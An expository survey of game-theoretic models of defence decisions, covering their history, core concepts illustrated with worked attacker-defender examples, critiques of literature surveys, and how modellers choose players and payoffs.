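# Game-theoretic models of defence and military decisions: what the literature covers and how the models are built

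## What a game model of a defence decision contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. A game is a model of such a decision in which each party, called a player, takes the others' reasoning into account. Since the 1940s, analysts have built these models for defence decisions, such as how to divide forces, which targets to protect, where to patrol, how to intercept a missile, how to deter an attack and what to keep secret.

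John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory in 1944, and within ten years the theory had reached military readers. John Williams, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND, wrote a primer, *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), with bombers and military installations among its examples. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) used two battles of the Second World War to compare US doctrine for commanders' decisions with the new theory. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, quotes P.M.S. Blackett, who had organised British operational research during the war and thought the theory's influence "almost wholly detrimental". Blackett argued that if the theory worked, investors and card players would have taken it up. O'Neill also found almost no game models in the works cited by the many later writers who credited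 game theory with shaping American nuclear strategy in the 1950s. RAND applied the theory to military tactics, and with a couple of exceptions, substantial models of international strategy appeared only in the later 1960s.

### When a decision calls for a game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river with three bridges to explain why game theory is needed. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. A traveller who knows these figures takes the safe bridge. The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting at one of the bridges on the far side. Because the safe bridge is the obvious choice, the pursuer has a reason to wait there. That gives the fugitive a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work that out too. More data on the rocks would not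 show the fugitive where the pursuer is, because her position depends on what she expects the fugitive to do.

A defence decision calls for a game when the adversary, like the pursuer, has its own aims, forms a view of what the defender will do, and acts on that view. Decision analysis is enough for a threat such as a storm heading for a naval base, which has no aims and doesn't anticipate the defender. The analyst gives each uncertain event a probability and picks the action with the best expected result. In a game, the analyst works out the adversary's moves from its interests instead of assigning them probabilities in advance. A very small change to a model can turn a decision analysis into a game. O'Neill gives the example of Glenn Snyder's 1961 model of deterrence, which assumed probabilities of a Soviet attack. Alexander George and Richard Smoke made it a game when they retold it in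 1974 and left those probabilities out.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can go wrong when experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker may avoid the top two because it expects defences there, avoid the bottom two because they seem too unlikely to succeed, and carry out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

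Secrecy does not remove the problem, as their numerical example shows. Attack plans A and B would each kill a million people if they succeeded. Both sides start out believing that A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B 60 per cent. The defender can prepare heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from its success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst who goes by these figures expects B and prepares against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, which has probability 0.6, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Preparing against B alone then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

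This attacker does not react to the defences; the mistake is to ignore what it can learn. The example therefore supports modelling the adversary's decision, but it does not show that one must always solve a game. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest across all the attack probabilities that the defender cannot rule out. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, leave the choice of method to the analyst, and compare event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods on the problem of screening containers for radiological material. As a middle course, the analyst can model the adversary's decision, derive a probability for each of its actions, and use those probabilities in an ordinary decision analysis for the defender.

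Assigned probabilities are still useful when an adversary follows a fixed routine or cannot form any view of the defender. Such an adversary is closer to a natural hazard than to a strategic opponent, and a defender who knows its habits may do better by exploiting them than by preparing for the cleverest possible enemy. *The Compleat Strategyst* acknowledges this when it describes game theory as conservative, in that it does not assume that the enemy is ignorant or stupid.

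Wargames have human players, whereas game models do not. The US Joint Staff's definition of wargaming, which the maritime security think tank CIMSEC reproduces, requires people who make decisions in an artificial setting and respond to the consequences. Peter Perla's 1990 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School quotes, likewise includes players on opposing sides who shape the course of events. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* argues that the real advantage of a wargame is this human element, with players who feel their losses. In a game model, the modeller states the assumptions precisely and derives each side's best strategy, and O'Neill does not count anything less as a game model. Players in a wargame may find a move that nobody had listed, while a game model includes only the moves the modeller lists beforehand. But the modeller can prove that a strategy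 is the best available under the model's assumptions, which no number of wargames can do.

### The terms, with military illustrations

An example from *The Compleat Strategyst* introduces most of the terms used in these models. Two Blue bombers fly together, and only one carries the bomb. A Red fighter has time for a single pass at one of them. One position in the formation is better protected than the other because of the directions in which the guns can fire.

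The players are the parties whose choices the model represents, here Blue and Red. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. Blue can put the bomb in the protected or the exposed position, and Red can attack either. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. For Blue it is the chance that the bomb carrier survives, which is 100 per cent if Red attacks the other aircraft, 80 per cent if Red attacks the carrier in the protected position and 60 per cent if Red attacks it in the exposed one. When chance affects the outcome, as it does here, the payoff is an average over the possible results. This assumes that only the average matters to the player. An even chance of winning or losing 1 has the same average as an even chance of winning or losing 1,000, but a commander whom the larger loss would ruin has good reason to treat them differently.

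In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the bomb carrier's survival. A crisis between two nuclear powers is non-zero-sum, since a war could leave both worse off. *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) is a US Army monograph on the zero-sum case. Cantwell finds the zero-sum assumption close to the one that army planners already make, and considers reducing a complex situation to a table of payoffs the harder task.

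Moves are simultaneous when neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, even if they choose at different times. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) describes an example from early 1943. American commanders knew from radio intercepts where a Japanese invasion convoy would start, where it was going and when, but they had to decide where to search without knowing its route. Moves are sequential when one side can see the other's choice first, as when an attacker photographs a defender's air defences before picking a target.

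Under complete information, each player knows the other's aims and strength. Under incomplete information, at least one player does not know some of this. Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theory in Defence Applications*, retell a Chinese legend about the general Li Guang, who had only a hundred horsemen when he met a Xiongnu force of thousands. He moved to engage as though a larger army stood behind him. The enemy general could not tell whether one did, and withdrew. Imperfect information is different and means that a player has not seen the other side's earlier moves. Modellers of past battles can easily misjudge what a commander knew. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, reports that facts revealed long after Haywood's article bear on the core of its analysis.

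A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. If Blue always puts the bomb in the protected position, Red will always attack there, and 80 per cent of the bombs get through. Suppose Blue instead chooses the protected position at random two times in three. If Red attacks the protected position, the bomb gets through with probability 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 100 = 86⅔ per cent. If Red attacks the exposed position, the probability is 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 60, which is also 86⅔ per cent. This holds even if Red knows how often Blue uses each position, provided the draw for the next mission stays secret.

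A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Ho and colleagues describe a study that applies this concept to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century naval battles. Opposing fleets sailed in parallel lines and fired broadsides, and neither could gain by leaving its line to rake the enemy's sterns. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Many games have several, and a planner cannot determine which to expect from the concept alone.

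For two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives more. Write E(x, y) for Blue's expected payoff when Blue plays the mixed strategy x and Red plays y. Then

max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)] = v.

The most that Blue can guarantee itself equals the least to which Red can hold Blue. This number, v, is the value of the game, which is 86⅔ per cent for the bombers. If both sides can reach it with single, unmixed strategies, the game has a saddle point. *The Compleat Strategyst* puts the chance of that at only about one in ten for a four-by-four table of random numbers. Ho and colleagues are imprecise when they give "pure saddle point" as another name for the minimax solution, because the theorem guarantees a solution in mixed strategies but not in pure ones.

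In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cortez burning his ships in full view of the Aztecs, so that his soldiers could not retreat and the enemy knew it. A defender can also commit to probabilities. In *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025), the defender fixes the probabilities with which it protects its assets, and the attacker then chooses its best reply. Patrol planners also use this arrangement.

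### Two targets and one guard

A defender has two installations, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, and can guard only one of them. An attacker can strike only one. A strike succeeds unless the target is guarded. The two sides choose simultaneously, and the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. The setting comes from *The Compleat Strategyst*, where the payoffs are the value that survives; the table below shows the value lost instead.

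| | Attacker strikes the larger target | Attacker strikes the lesser target |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the larger target | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the lesser target | 3 | 0 |

If the defender makes a fixed choice, the best option is to guard the larger target, which limits the loss to 1. No fixed choice guarantees the attacker more than 0. Because these two values differ, the game has no saddle point, and both sides have to randomize their choices.

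Let p be the probability that the defender guards the larger target. A strike on that target succeeds with probability 1 − p and costs 3, so its expected cost is 3(1 − p). A strike on the lesser target succeeds whenever the guard is at the larger one, so its expected cost is p. The attacker will pick whichever is higher. As p rises the first expression falls and the second grows, so the defender does best where they meet:

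3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The expected loss is then 3/4 whichever target the attacker strikes. Any other p raises the expected loss, to 1.2 at p = 0.6, where the attacker strikes the larger target, and to 0.9 at p = 0.9, where it strikes the lesser one.

Now let q be the probability that the attacker strikes the larger target. If the defender guards the larger target, the expected loss is 1 − q, from strikes on the lesser one. If the defender guards the lesser target, it is 3q. The defender will pick whichever is lower, so the attacker does best where these are equal:

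1 − q = 3q, which gives q = 1/4.

The expected loss is again 3/4. The defender can guarantee an expected loss of at most 3/4 and the attacker can guarantee at least 3/4, so 3/4 is the value of the game.

In equilibrium the attacker strikes the larger target only one time in four. The defender guards that target with probability p = 3/4, so a strike on it brings 3 with probability 1/4, while a strike on the lesser target brings 1 with probability 3/4. Both are worth 3/4, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. The defender's possible replies determine how often the attacker strikes each. If the attacker struck the larger target with a probability q greater than 1/4, the defender could always guard it and hold the expected loss to 1 − q, which is less than 3/4. The attacker would get 1/2 at q = 1/2 and 1/4 at q = 3/4. In equilibrium a successful strike on the larger target has probability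 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 and one on the lesser target 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so three-quarters of the expected loss falls on the less valuable target.

In both the bomber game and the installation game, the attacker strikes more often where a success does less damage, because the defender leaves that opening more often. In the bomber game, a Red attack that finds the bomb lowers Blue's chance of survival by 40 percentage points in the exposed position and 20 in the protected one, and Red attacks the protected position twice as often. In the installation game, the losses are 3 and 1, and the attacker strikes three times as often where the loss is 1.

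Tsebelis states that, in general, when a game has only a mixed equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs changes only the other player's equilibrium strategy. If the defender comes to value the larger installation at 9 while the attacker still values it at 3, the game is no longer zero-sum. The defender still guards the larger target with probability 3/4, because that leaves the attacker indifferent. The attacker now strikes it with probability q = 1/10, because the defender is indifferent when 1 − q = 9q. The defender's expected loss becomes 9/10.

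The defender can now benefit from committing publicly to a strategy. If it commits to guarding the larger target slightly more than three times in four, the attacker strictly prefers the smaller one, and the expected loss drops to just over 3/4. In the zero-sum version, the same announcement would not help the defender, though announcing the equilibrium odds would not hurt it either.

A planner can rely more on the defender's 3/4 than on the attacker's 1/4. In the zero-sum game, the defender's odds guarantee an expected loss of 3/4, even if the attacker is foolish or has read the plan. The attacker's odds are only a prediction, and an attacker facing that defence would do just as well with any other odds.

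### The five choices every modeller makes

The two-target result would change if any one of five modelling choices changed: who the players are, what their payoffs are, what order they move in, what each side knows and how rational the players are.

| Choice | In the two-target game | One alternative, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One defender, one attacker | Each installation has its own owner and guard: an owner who adds protection can push the attacker towards the other site, and has no reason to count that cost |
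| Payoffs | The attacker gains what the defender loses | The defender alone values the larger site at 9: the attacker strikes it one time in ten |
| Order of moves | Simultaneous | The attacker sees where the guard stands: the defender guards the larger site and loses 1 |
| Information | Both sides know what each site is worth | The attacker cannot tell which site is the larger: it strikes at even odds, the defender always guards the larger, and the expected loss is 1/2 |
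| Rationality | Each side chooses its best reply | The attacker always goes for the bigger prize: the defender always guards it and loses nothing, but loses 1 if it has misjudged the attacker |

The modeller has to make these five choices, because the mathematics does not determine them. O'Neill argues, against critics who suppose otherwise, that game theory does not require the players to be states or their aim to be the national interest. One model of the Vietnam War, for example, had North Vietnam, President Johnson and the American public as its three players. The later sections show how modellers make these choices for different decisions, from dividing forces among battlefields to keeping secrets.

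## What the surveys have counted

Surveys of the field only partly show how often modellers make each of these five choices. In a survey for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, O'Neill set out to describe the models without grading them. The survey is fairly complete on international relations up to 1990 and covers the main subjects in military operations. Ho and colleagues classified 29 papers that a team from defence, universities and industry picked from Scopus and Google Scholar.

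In *A Review of Attacker-Defender Games*, Hunt and Zhuang (2024) collected 127 journal articles using the stricter procedure of a systematic review. In an attacker-defender game, one side spends resources on protection and the other chooses where or how hard to attack. According to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Hunt and Zhuang work, the articles were published from 2005 to 2021, and uses of the games include protecting infrastructure, inspection and screening, and patrolling.

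Of a dozen reviews of attack, defence and cyber security published by 2024, eight were about cyber security. The other four, including Hunt and Zhuang's, barely covered it.

### How often modellers make each choice

Ho and colleagues print a classification code beside each of their 29 papers. The codes add up as follows.

| Feature | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Domain | Air 10, cyber 7, land 4, naval 3, space 2, several or none given 3 |
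| Players | Two 14, three 2, more than three 12, varying 1 |
| Payoffs | Zero-sum 25, non-zero-sum 4 |
| Coalitions | Non-cooperative 25, cooperative 4 |
| Time | Separate decision points 24, continuous 5 |
| Order of moves | Simultaneous 10, undefined code 19 |

In a non-cooperative game each player pursues its own payoff, while in a cooperative game the players form coalitions and share the gains. All 25 non-cooperative games in this table are coded as zero-sum and all four cooperative games as non-zero-sum, although the two distinctions are separate. The table therefore includes no game in which adversaries pursue their own interests but could both end up worse off, as two nuclear powers in a crisis could.

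The figure of 25 is too high. In one of these papers the players are radars choosing which targets to track, and Ho and colleagues themselves describe them as having common interests in the basic version, which is the opposite of a zero-sum game. In another, by Bier and colleagues, the attacker and the defender each put their own value on a target, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

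This table does not show how many papers use each order of moves. No paper has the code for sequential moves, and 19 have the code "Slt", which the key does not define. "Slt" cannot stand for a single order of moves, because the table assigns it both to a payoff table for aircraft against air-defence missiles and to the legend of Li Guang, in which the enemy general sees the horsemen advance before deciding.

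The number of players is also hard to interpret. In two papers on defending ships against missiles, the players are the ships, which are on the same side, and the missiles are not players. The text describes a model of guerrilla war as having two players, the rebels and the government, but the table lists it as having more than three.

The domain totals have similar problems. Three of the seven "cyber" papers deal with airport security, transport networks and counter-terrorism. The text puts them under national security, which has no code in the key. The text also discusses 11 papers that the table omits, seven of them in the section on aerial warfare. The table is therefore good evidence that this sample leans towards air warfare and games with separate decision points, but poor evidence for any exact share.

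Ho and colleagues' table has no column for information or rationality, but Hunt and Zhuang report that most of the 127 articles they surveyed assume complete information, perfect rationality and risk neutrality. Perfectly rational players always choose their best reply, and risk-neutral players care only about the average payoff.

Most of the articles also reach a closed-form solution (a formula that gives the answer directly), probably in large part because of their assumptions. Hunt and Zhuang found that dropping these assumptions can make a model intractable, and that the modeller then needs new ones about how to represent the uncertainty. The popularity of complete information is therefore better evidence of what modellers can solve than of what real attackers know.

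Attacker-defender models usually have one attacker and one defender, with the defender moving first. They also tend to be static. *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026), a paper on pressure against Iran, says the overwhelming majority of Hunt and Zhuang's articles either solve a one-off allocation of resources or assume a constant threat. It says very few have a defender whose condition changes continuously while the attacker watches and responds. The paper makes this claim in a literature review meant to identify a research gap, so "overwhelming" may overstate the share.

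### Why military models were more mathematical

O'Neill divides the field into international relations and military operations. International relations covers subjects such as arms control, deterrence, alliances and the outbreak of war. Military operations covers missile defence, air campaigns, search, pursuit and communications. The reference list has about 20 publications from the 1960s with game models of international relations, 50 from the 1970s and 180 from the 1980s. O'Neill gives no matching figures for military operations, so we cannot compare the sizes of the two parts.

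The military models were more advanced mathematically, which O'Neill attributes mainly to their subject matter. Military analysts deal with objects that move through space and destroy each other according to the physics of weapons, and with forces that a commander can measure and divide among missions. The aim is also clearer, for example to seize territory or to destroy as much of the enemy's force as possible while preserving one's own. Analysts can often treat the game as zero-sum, which gives it a single value.

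Military hardware can supply much of a model, as it did in a problem that RAND studied in the late 1950s. Crews had to raise the first intercontinental missiles out of their shelters before firing them, which made the missiles easier to destroy. In the game, the missile base chooses its firing times and the attacker chooses when its warheads arrive. A warhead destroys a sheltered missile with one probability and an exposed missile with a higher one. The payoff is the number of missiles that the base launches. Every part of this game is a time, a probability or a count. By 1962 the problem was less relevant because the United States had begun deploying missiles that fired directly from their silos.

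A diplomatic crisis gives a modeller much less structure. The parties are not usually dividing money or goods, which would help the modeller describe their preferences, and the game may have no clear end. Even basic terms are unsettled, so the modeller has to decide, for example, what "showing resolve" consists of before modelling a government that does it.

O'Neill's other explanation is the modellers' training. Most who worked on international relations began as social scientists and learned the mathematics on their own. They chose problems that mattered for policy and discussed them with colleagues who did not use mathematics, but some of their models had a wrong solution or none. Many studies of particular crises used tables with two choices for each side. O'Neill thought these tables were often too simple, and found that some of the best-known were easier to understand if the reader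 imagined the sides moving in turn.

Using more mathematics does not make the military models more accurate. O'Neill notes that no military model includes enough factors to be exactly right, so analysts looked for general principles to apply in similar situations. The comparison also dates from 1990, when the mathematics of incomplete information was fairly new and O'Neill expected it to improve the work on international relations.

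### Where the categories conflict

O'Neill sorts papers by subject, Ho and colleagues mainly by where the fighting happens, and Hunt and Zhuang mainly by how the modeller sets up and solves the game. Hunt and Zhuang would class a model of guarding several sites against an attacker as an attacker-defender game wherever the sites were. Ho and colleagues code one such paper by Bier and colleagues as land warfare, and a related paper by Bier, on counter-terrorism, as cyber warfare. Counting the land warfare papers would therefore give the wrong total for work on protecting targets.

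The word "cooperation" can mislead readers who move between the surveys. Much of the work on cooperation in O'Neill's survey uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Modellers ask whether rivals who play it repeatedly will refrain from cheating. Ho and colleagues would class this as a non-cooperative game because each player acts for itself.

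Ho and colleagues also split command and control into four types of warfare: allocating resources, manipulating information, controlling weapons and monitoring the adversary. The boundaries between the types are unclear in practice. Ho and colleagues code a paper on tracking a target with a network of sensors as manipulating information, but one on choosing which targets a radar should track as monitoring the adversary. They code the paper on Li Guang's bluff as allocating resources, though it seems to be a plain case of manipulating information.

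### Papers that rarely cite one another

Ho and colleagues also searched Google Scholar in December 2021 for citations among the 29 papers and found eight. These link about 2 per cent of the 406 possible pairs. No paper is cited by more than two of the others, and 22 are cited by none.

The eight citations link authors working on much the same problem. Six connect papers on radar, jamming and the defence of ships against missiles. The seventh is from a work on missile guidance to an earlier one on guiding interceptors, and the eighth is from a paper by Bier and colleagues to another of Bier's papers.

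Ho and colleagues find this surprising because the papers average 35 citations each from all sources. That average is misleading because Bier and colleagues' paper on choosing what to protect accounts for 388 of the 1,014 citations. The median is nine, so many of the 29 papers are not cited much by anyone.

The choice of papers must also explain some of the result. The reviewers wanted to span the field, so their set includes papers on satellite routing, guerrilla war and bidding for defence contracts. An author writing on one of these subjects has little reason to cite work on the others. A better test would take papers that solve the same kind of game for different services and check whether their authors knew of each other. Ho and colleagues concede that the reasons are hard to identify, but they suggest that researchers see a paper on another kind of warfare as a different subject and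 do not read it.

Where the separation is real, people duplicate each other's work. O'Neill describes a 1984 model of the naval arms race between the world wars, in which each side chose whether its ships should emphasize armour, firepower, speed or range. The model graded payoffs only as high, medium or low, a technique the economist Thomas Schelling had described in 1964. A similar method had been devised for a secret British Army report in 1954, to balance gun against armour in a tank.

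Some social scientists went further and built new theories. One, hypergame analysis, deals with conflicts in which one side misunderstands the other's goals. O'Neill argues that games of incomplete information would have sufficed.

Ho and colleagues expect more contact between researchers to help methods developed for one domain get used in another. More contact might also broaden the payoffs, which authors tend to define as is customary in their own domain, such as casualties in land warfare and public confidence in national security. But methods can spread without direct citations. Two of the papers that Ho and colleagues describe, one on air combat beyond visual range and one on defending cities against missiles, use the double-oracle algorithm, a technique for large games. Their authors could have found it in general work on solving games.

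### What the samples leave out

Every survey misses an unknown amount of work because it is secret. When O'Neill was writing, some military studies appeared in open journals such as *Operations Research* and *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, but many were reports from government laboratories, institutes and consulting firms. A US government service sold some of the unclassified reports. Others were unpublicised or secret, and some journals were secret too. Even game theorists with a security clearance could be unaware of their colleagues' work. O'Neill suspected that the open papers on jamming were a small part of the research on it and that the rest was classified.

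A count of open papers includes only what authors were able to publish. Armed forces probably classify the models closest to their own plans and weapons, which would tilt the open literature towards abstract problems and invented numbers. Nobody can estimate the size of that bias from open sources. Secrecy also weakens the common complaint that few models have influenced a decision, since a model that did so might well be classified.

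Coverage is also uneven across countries. Most of the military research in O'Neill's survey is American, because American work was the easiest to access. O'Neill found no direct evidence for or against claims that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Soviet textbooks went no deeper than Western works, and many of the general manuals recommended game theory without the usual Western warnings against taking the results literally.

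Ho and colleagues considered only papers in English. Eleven of their 29 papers come from the United States, four each from Britain and China, and none from Russia. A survey limited to English can even miss other reviews, such as *A Systematic Review of the Security Game Approach in the Strategic Protection of Assets* (title translated), which is in Persian.

Experts chose the 29 papers in Ho and colleagues' survey. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they made no exhaustive search, and they give no rule that someone else could use to select the same papers. The shares in their table therefore describe the experts' choices and cannot be taken to represent the whole field. Hunt and Zhuang's procedure is a better basis for generalizing, but only about attacker-defender games in journals. It leaves out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

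The effect of selection is easiest to see in naval warfare. Ho and colleagues find surprisingly little open literature on it and recommend it as an area for new research. Only three of the papers they classified have the naval code, two on defending ships against missiles and one on radar jamming. O'Neill's survey, 32 years older, mentions games about anti-submarine patrols, minelaying, convoy routes, the mix of aircraft on a carrier and a ship evading a bomber. Much of the gap comes from Ho and colleagues' sample, although some of the work O'Neill mentions is old or was hard to obtain, and the open literature on current naval operations may well be thin. A modeller with a naval problem should therefore search the operations research journals before concluding that nobody has tried it.

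Newer publications do not seem to have updated these counts. *Game Theory in Cybersecurity* (Egan, Gautam and Ben-Idris, 2025) is a five-page conference paper that explains each field to specialists in the other. *Global Trends in Wargaming Research in Military Education* (2026) reports much larger numbers. Its Scopus search for military games together with training, education or simulation found 3,962 records from 2005 to 2026, including work on mathematical game theory. A second set excludes game theory and has 1,954 records, but it goes back to 1915, so the difference between the two totals is not the number of game theory papers.

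## Setting the players and the payoffs

Most attacker-defender models have one player on each side, even when a side is a whole state with ministries, armed services and voters. This fits realism, the school of international relations that treats each state as a single decision-maker. The assumption is easier to justify for a tactical decision, where one commander gives the orders and has a clear aim, than for a government.

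### When a state can be one player

A player needs consistent preferences, because the modeller has to attach a payoff to every outcome. Groups do not always have them. Suppose three equal factions in a cabinet vote on whether to strike, blockade or negotiate. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers a blockade, then negotiation, then a strike, and the third prefers negotiation, then a strike, then a blockade. A majority then prefers a strike to a blockade, a blockade to negotiation, and negotiation to a strike. No set of payoffs can represent this cabinet's preferences, and its decision will depend on the order of the votes.

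O'Neill reports that in 1988 Achen set out conditions under which a state acts as if it had a single set of payoffs, even though competing domestic groups determine its behaviour. When those conditions hold, the modeller can treat the state as one player, but its payoffs summarise a political process and may not match anyone's idea of the national interest.

Misidentifying the players can distort a reading of the enemy. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises a study which concluded that the defence industry, rather than the high command, played a key role in driving the Soviet arms build-up. American analysts had underestimated the industry's influence and so exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were. Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study for the US Defense Department,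 was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role.

Some models include domestic groups as players. Brito and Intriligator proposed a game between the United States and the Soviet Union with six players: each country's government, voters and military-industrial complex. The two military-industrial complexes cannot collude directly, but each knows how to act so that both benefit.

Modellers treat allies as separate players when the allies can refuse to help. Ho and colleagues describe a model by Evers in which a country threatened by ballistic missiles asks its neighbours to fire at them earlier in their flight. The countries shoot in turn, each firing only if the missile is still flying. A neighbour that joins may become a target, so the countries also bargain over how to share the savings from a successful interception. A model that treated the whole alliance as one player would leave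 out that bargaining.

Adding an attacker can change the defender's best strategy. In the two-target game, with one guard and installations worth 3 and 1, the defender has to randomize. But if two attackers can agree to strike one installation each, the defender will lose whichever one it leaves open, so it should always guard the more valuable one and accept a certain loss of 1. If the two attackers had different aims, the modeller would need separate payoffs for each, and the minimax theorem would no longer apply because it covers only two players.

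### What the payoffs measure

Payoffs in military models are usually based on the physical result of an engagement. The table uses examples from O'Neill and from Ho and colleagues.

| Decision | Payoff | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter intercepts an atomic bomber | Probability that the fighter destroys the bomber | Whether the fighter survives |
| Missiles attack several defended sites | Total value of the sites destroyed | Extra harm when the loss of one site makes another loss worse |
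| Artillery fires before an infantry assault | Ratio of the two infantry forces when they meet | Civilian losses |
| A searcher looks for a hidden enemy | Time taken, or the chance of success within a time limit | Danger to the searcher, unless the modeller adds it as a cost |
| An attacker combines air strikes with cyber attacks on air defences | Expected deaths | Economic damage and public confidence |

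A narrow payoff can be reasonable. After the Second World War, analysts of air defence left the fighter's survival out of the payoff because the loss of a fighter was so small compared with the damage one atomic bomb could do. The same payoff would be a poor choice for a long conventional bombing campaign, because the defender needs its fighters again the next day.

Ho and colleagues say that most types of warfare also involve indirect economic costs, opportunity costs, costs to allies and political considerations, which modellers often leave out. Some models include a few of these. In a model of guerrilla war by Gries and colleagues, economic and social effects matter much more than military losses. Cioaca's model of airport security multiplies each target's value by the probability of an attack and the probability that it succeeds, then adds up the results. The model therefore needs a figure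 for human losses, which is hard to justify, and one for material damage, which can later lead to job losses and the airport's closure.

Leaving a loss out of the payoffs can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the lesser installation stands on an ally's territory, and losing it would do political damage worth 3 on top of its military value of 1. If the attacker values that damage as much as the defender does, this installation is worth 4 and the other 3. The defender should then guard it four times in seven, rather than the one time in four implied by military value alone.

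### When zero-sum is a fair assumption

A game is zero-sum only if the two sides rank all outcomes, and all gambles between outcomes, in exactly opposite order. The modeller can test this by looking for a pair of outcomes that both sides rank the same way. A duel between a missile and an interceptor has no such pair, since the missile either gets through or does not. A war that both governments would rather end is not zero-sum, because both prefer ending it to fighting on.

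Pugh and Mayberry argued for treating even such a war as zero-sum. They started from John Nash's bargaining theory, in which the terms of a deal depend on how each side would fare without one. Both sides may gain from a settlement, but each fights for better terms, and better terms for one are worse for the other. The argument applies to the conduct of the war once both sides expect to negotiate, but not to the decision to start it or to escalation that could destroy what they are bargaining over.

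If the modeller assumes that a two-player game is zero-sum, the game has a single value and each side has a strategy that guarantees it. If there are several equilibria, they all have the same value, and each side can take its strategy from any of them without knowing which one the other side is using. The modeller also needs only one set of payoffs, which is useful because a defender usually knows its own losses better than the enemy's aims.

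In the two-target game, the defender can hold its expected loss to 0.75 whatever the attacker wants, but the zero-sum model can be badly wrong about what the attacker will do. Suppose the attacker loses 0.8 in men and equipment on each raid, which the defender does not count as a gain, and can choose not to raid. If the defender guards the larger installation three times in four, a raid on either site gains the attacker 0.75 on average, less than the 0.8 it loses, so it stays at home and the defender loses nothing. A zero-sum model that counted only damage to the installations would still give an expected loss of 0.75, and the defender might pay for a second guard as a result.

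### Where the numbers come from

Modellers can get the probability that an interceptor hits from trials and engineering data, but they have to ask someone how bad an outcome would be. In one standard method, an officer considers two installations and says what chance of losing the more valuable one would be as bad as losing the other for certain. If the answer is one in three, the more valuable installation is worth three times as much as the other.

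An enemy will not usually tell analysts how it values the possible outcomes. In 1959 Goldhamer, Marshall and Leites, writing at RAND on whether to target Soviet nuclear forces, polled their fellow strategists on how the Soviet Union would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. O'Neill calls their report probably the most influential game analysis of a specific situation. It was not a complete game, because its multi-stage decision tree lacked some of the payoffs and probabilities, including the payoff for an American surrender.

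A poll of colleagues measures what they believe about the enemy, and they may all make the same mistake. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that American analysts in the early Cold War routinely attributed their own preferences to Soviet leaders and persistently misjudged the threat as a result. Analysts can also agree on the facts and still disagree about the payoffs. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) describes two groups of analysts who both started from the Soviet Union's loss of 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War. One group concluded that the Soviet Union would accept proportionately heavy losses to eliminate the United States as a major power, and the other concluded that far fewer casualties would deter it.

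Other researchers went outside their own institutions. Delver approached senior officers at the Royal Netherlands Naval Academy for a study of how NATO's maritime strategy affected relations between the superpowers. Lumsden interviewed Greek students about the Cyprus crisis but could not interview Turkish students. Plous sent questionnaires to every member of the US Senate, the Israeli Knesset, the Australian Parliament and the Soviet Politburo, asking how much each superpower would benefit if one or both made large cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Thirty-two senators returned data, and the Politburo did not respond.

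*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) proposes that the arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides most prefer mutual disarmament but each believes that the other would rather be the only one armed. The usual model was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does. If Plous is right, a modeller who asks only one side for both sets of payoffs will get the wrong game. The survey data came from the Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet elite, so the evidence on Soviet preferences is weak.

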